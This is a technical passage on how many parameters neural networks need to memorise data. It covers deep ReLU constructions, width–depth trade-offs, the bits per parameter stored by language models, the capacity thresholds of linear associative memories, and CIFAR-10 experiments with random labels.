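Finding the interval takes about √N layers, and so does reading its digits, because all the intervals share the same reading layers. No layer has more than 12 units, so the network has about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, plus the d weights of the projection. This is close to the minimum, because a ReLU network with p parameters has a VC dimension of at most order p², so fitting every labelling of N points takes at least order √N parameters.

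The weights need very high precision, though. Baum's counting argument for limited-precision weights implies that a network with only √N parameters needs about √N bits per weight, up to logarithmic factors. For 60,000 points in the 784-dimensional unit ball, at least 1 apart, each position takes 41 bits and each interval holds about 60 points, so a single weight has to store about 2,500 bits, compared with 16 or 32 in a standard weight.

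The saving also appears only for much larger N. If we set the unknown constants to 1, the formula gives about 3,500 layers for these points. Fully connected layers of 12 units would then have about 546,000 parameters, nine times the number of points.

The rule of one parameter per point therefore applies to shallow networks or to weights of limited precision. With a fixed number of bits per weight, the number of parameters must grow almost in proportion to N, regardless of depth. With unlimited precision and L layers, N/L parameters are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can find fits with far fewer parameters than points.

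### Trading width for depth

Yang and Yang extend this construction to networks with adjustable width and depth. For a fixed input dimension, a network with width W and L hidden layers can fit any N points in the unit ball that are at least δ apart, with labels from C classes, if

W²L² log W is of order N(log(1/δ) + log C).

Such a network has about W²L parameters, so depth reduces the number of parameters needed. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million points would need 20 layers of width 50 (about 50,000 parameters) or 100 layers of width 10 (about 10,000 parameters). Yang and Yang also prove a lower bound that matches up to logarithms when δ is no smaller than some fixed power of 1/N.

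Fitting real labels exactly still requires about N parameters at any depth, by the same dimension argument as for one hidden layer. Digit packing also needs the points to be separated, because even with only two labels, about N parameters are necessary if the smallest distance between points may be exponentially small in N (a 2026 theorem by Siegel, cited by Yang and Yang). The slab construction instead needs the points to be in general position.

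### Bits per parameter in language models

A language model predicts tokens (words or parts of words), each with thousands of possible values, so bits of information measure its capacity better than the number of labels does. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style transformers, the standard design for language models, on tokens drawn uniformly at random. Random tokens have no pattern, so a model can beat chance on its training data only by memorising it.

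A random token from a vocabulary of V has log₂ V bits of information. If the model gives it probability p, encoding it with the model takes only −log₂ p bits. The difference, added up over the data set, measures how much the model has stored. As the data set grew, this total rose, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. With a vocabulary of 1,024, where each token has 10 bits, this comes to one token for every 2.8 parameters.

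The models in the precision comparison had between 80,000 and 6.9 million parameters, and most stored between 3 and 4 bits per parameter. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. If training had stored labels in the digits of the weights, doubling the precision should have raised the average much more.

These figures are of the same order as the capacities for random binary labels, which range from two bits per weight for a single threshold unit to a predicted 3.8 for wide ReLU networks. But the binary-label capacities require a network to get every label right, while Morris and colleagues also count partial memorization. For example, they credit a model with 9 bits if it gives the right token a probability of ½ when chance is 1/1,024.

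They also found that double descent begins when the data set contains more bits than the model can store. This agrees with the account based on parameters and points, but measures both the model's capacity and the data in bits.

Estimates depend on the data and the training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, from a study of invented facts, and uses a range of 2 to 4. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, repeated the random-label measurement on small two-layer transformers and found only about 0.785 bits per parameter. Their models had to predict just one label at the end of each short sequence.

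They used this figure to study grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it predicts new data well. The task was division modulo a prime. For the prime 113, the training set has 6,328 examples with about 6.8 bits each, so by their estimate memorising it takes about 55,000 parameters. Larger models still learned the rule without first memorising the examples, so grokking did not begin at that size.

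Song and Ye explain this by comparing how long a model takes to memorise random labels with how long it takes to learn the rule. Memorisation is much faster when the model has spare capacity. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes through the data if the labels fill a tenth of the model's capacity, and about 3,100 if they fill half. Grokking began at roughly the model size where memorisation became faster than learning the rule. A network with enough capacity to memorise may therefore still learn the rule first.

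### Storing facts in a matrix

Linear associative memories are a simple model of how networks store facts. Suppose n random vectors v₁, …, vₙ in d dimensions represent questions, and n more random vectors u₁, …, uₙ represent their answers. A d-by-d matrix A scores answer j to question i as uⱼ·Avᵢ. The memory works if, for every question, the correct answer has the highest score.

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that for large d a suitable matrix almost certainly exists if d² is above 2n ln n, and almost certainly doesn't if d² is below it. A rough argument gives the same threshold. If A is scaled so that each correct score is about 1, the wrong scores behave like Gaussian numbers with standard deviation √n/d. The largest of n such numbers is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, or √(2n ln n)/d, which is below 1 if d² is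 above 2n ln n.

For d = 1,000, the matrix has a million parameters and the formula gives about 46,500 facts, or 21 parameters per fact. Each answer is one of 46,500 possibilities and so is worth 15.5 bits, which makes the matrix less inefficient than it seems when compared with one parameter per label. In general, n log₂ n equals d²/(2 ln 2) at the threshold, so the matrix stores about 0.72 bits per parameter at any size, without the logarithm that appears when we count facts.

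The formula is accurate only for very large d. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction of −3n ln ln n, which would raise the figure for d = 1,000 to about 67,000 facts.

They also consider a weaker requirement, in which each correct answer need only beat the average of the strongest fraction r of its competitors, which puts it within the top fraction r of the ranking. The number of facts is then proportional to d², with no logarithmic factor. For r = 10%, their formula gives about d²/4 facts, or four parameters per fact, if we allow a vanishing share of failures. As r approaches 1, the formula gives two facts per parameter, the same as Cover's capacity for a single threshold unit.

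*Factual recall in linear associative memories* uses Gardner's method to obtain the same threshold as Barnfield and colleagues, for a version in which every question has its own set of wrong answers. It also covers matrices of limited rank, which correspond to a linear network with a narrow hidden layer. A matrix of rank d/4 has only 44% as many degrees of freedom as a full matrix but can reach about 62% of the full matrix's capacity, measured by n ln n. Counting degrees of freedom therefore gives the right order but not the exact capacity.

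These results assume fixed vectors, but language models learn a vector for every token. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained both the vectors and the rest of a one-layer transformer on up to 49,920 random facts. They tuned the training carefully and allowed up to 40,000 passes through the data. The smallest width that could store all the facts grew like log N, so the number of parameters outside the table of token vectors grew like (log N)². They attribute the much faster, linear growth in earlier studies to shorter training and less tuning.

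But the table of vectors also stores information, and the number of tokens in these experiments grew with the number of facts. If the two grew in proportion, the total number of parameters and the information in the facts both grew like N log N. Morris and colleagues include the table in their parameter counts, so the two results don't conflict. Baum's argument about limited precision implies that (log N)² parameters with a fixed number of bits each couldn't store N random facts without the table.

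Basareh and colleagues also varied the number of layers, L, at a fixed width of 8. The number of facts grew more slowly than L, whereas the theory for deep ReLU networks allows it to grow like L² at fixed width. The architectures differ, and the training budget was fixed, but the result fits the small effect of precision that Morris and colleagues found. In both cases, there is no sign that training produces the digit-packing solutions.

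### Image networks with random labels

*Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) measured how wide a convolutional network must be to fit between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They trained 240 networks, each with three convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer, for up to 100 passes through the data. Widening every layer by the same factor multiplies the number of parameters by roughly the square of that factor, so if the number of parameters must be proportional to N, the required width should grow like N^0.5.

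With random labels on real images, the exponent was between 0.35 and 0.48, so the number of parameters grew like N^0.7 to N^0.96, a little more slowly than the simple count suggests. With true labels, the exponent was mostly lower, as expected if a pattern makes the labels easier to fit. When random pixels replaced the images, the exponent was between 0.5 and 0.93, so the number of parameters grew at least in proportion to N and sometimes much faster.

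A capacity limit alone can't explain this difference, because the labels are as unpredictable from random pixels as they are from images with random labels. The training method also mattered, since the highest exponents for random pixels came from runs in which the batch size and learning rate increased with the size of the data set. Each setting was run only once, and a longer run might have succeeded at a smaller width. The exponents therefore describe what this training achieved in 100 passes and may not be the networks' true capacity.

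Attri and Guth also found that larger data sets took fewer passes to fit. For a network four times the base width, trained with a fixed batch size, fitting 95% of the labels took about a + b/N passes. With random labels, a was 34.7 and b was about 75,000, which gives roughly 59 passes for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000. They conclude that the network doesn't memorise the examples independently, because adding unrelated examples reduces the number of passes needed.

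A simpler possible explanation is that the network needs a fixed 75,000 presentations to get training started, and then about 35 per image. This fits the formula, because multiplying it by N gives aN + b presentations in total. With 108 images per batch, the start-up takes about 700 training steps. The value of b was almost the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels, which is consistent with a general start-up phase. If this explanation is right, the extra examples don't have to help the network memorise one another, because the number of presentations per image falls simply by spreading the start-up over more images.
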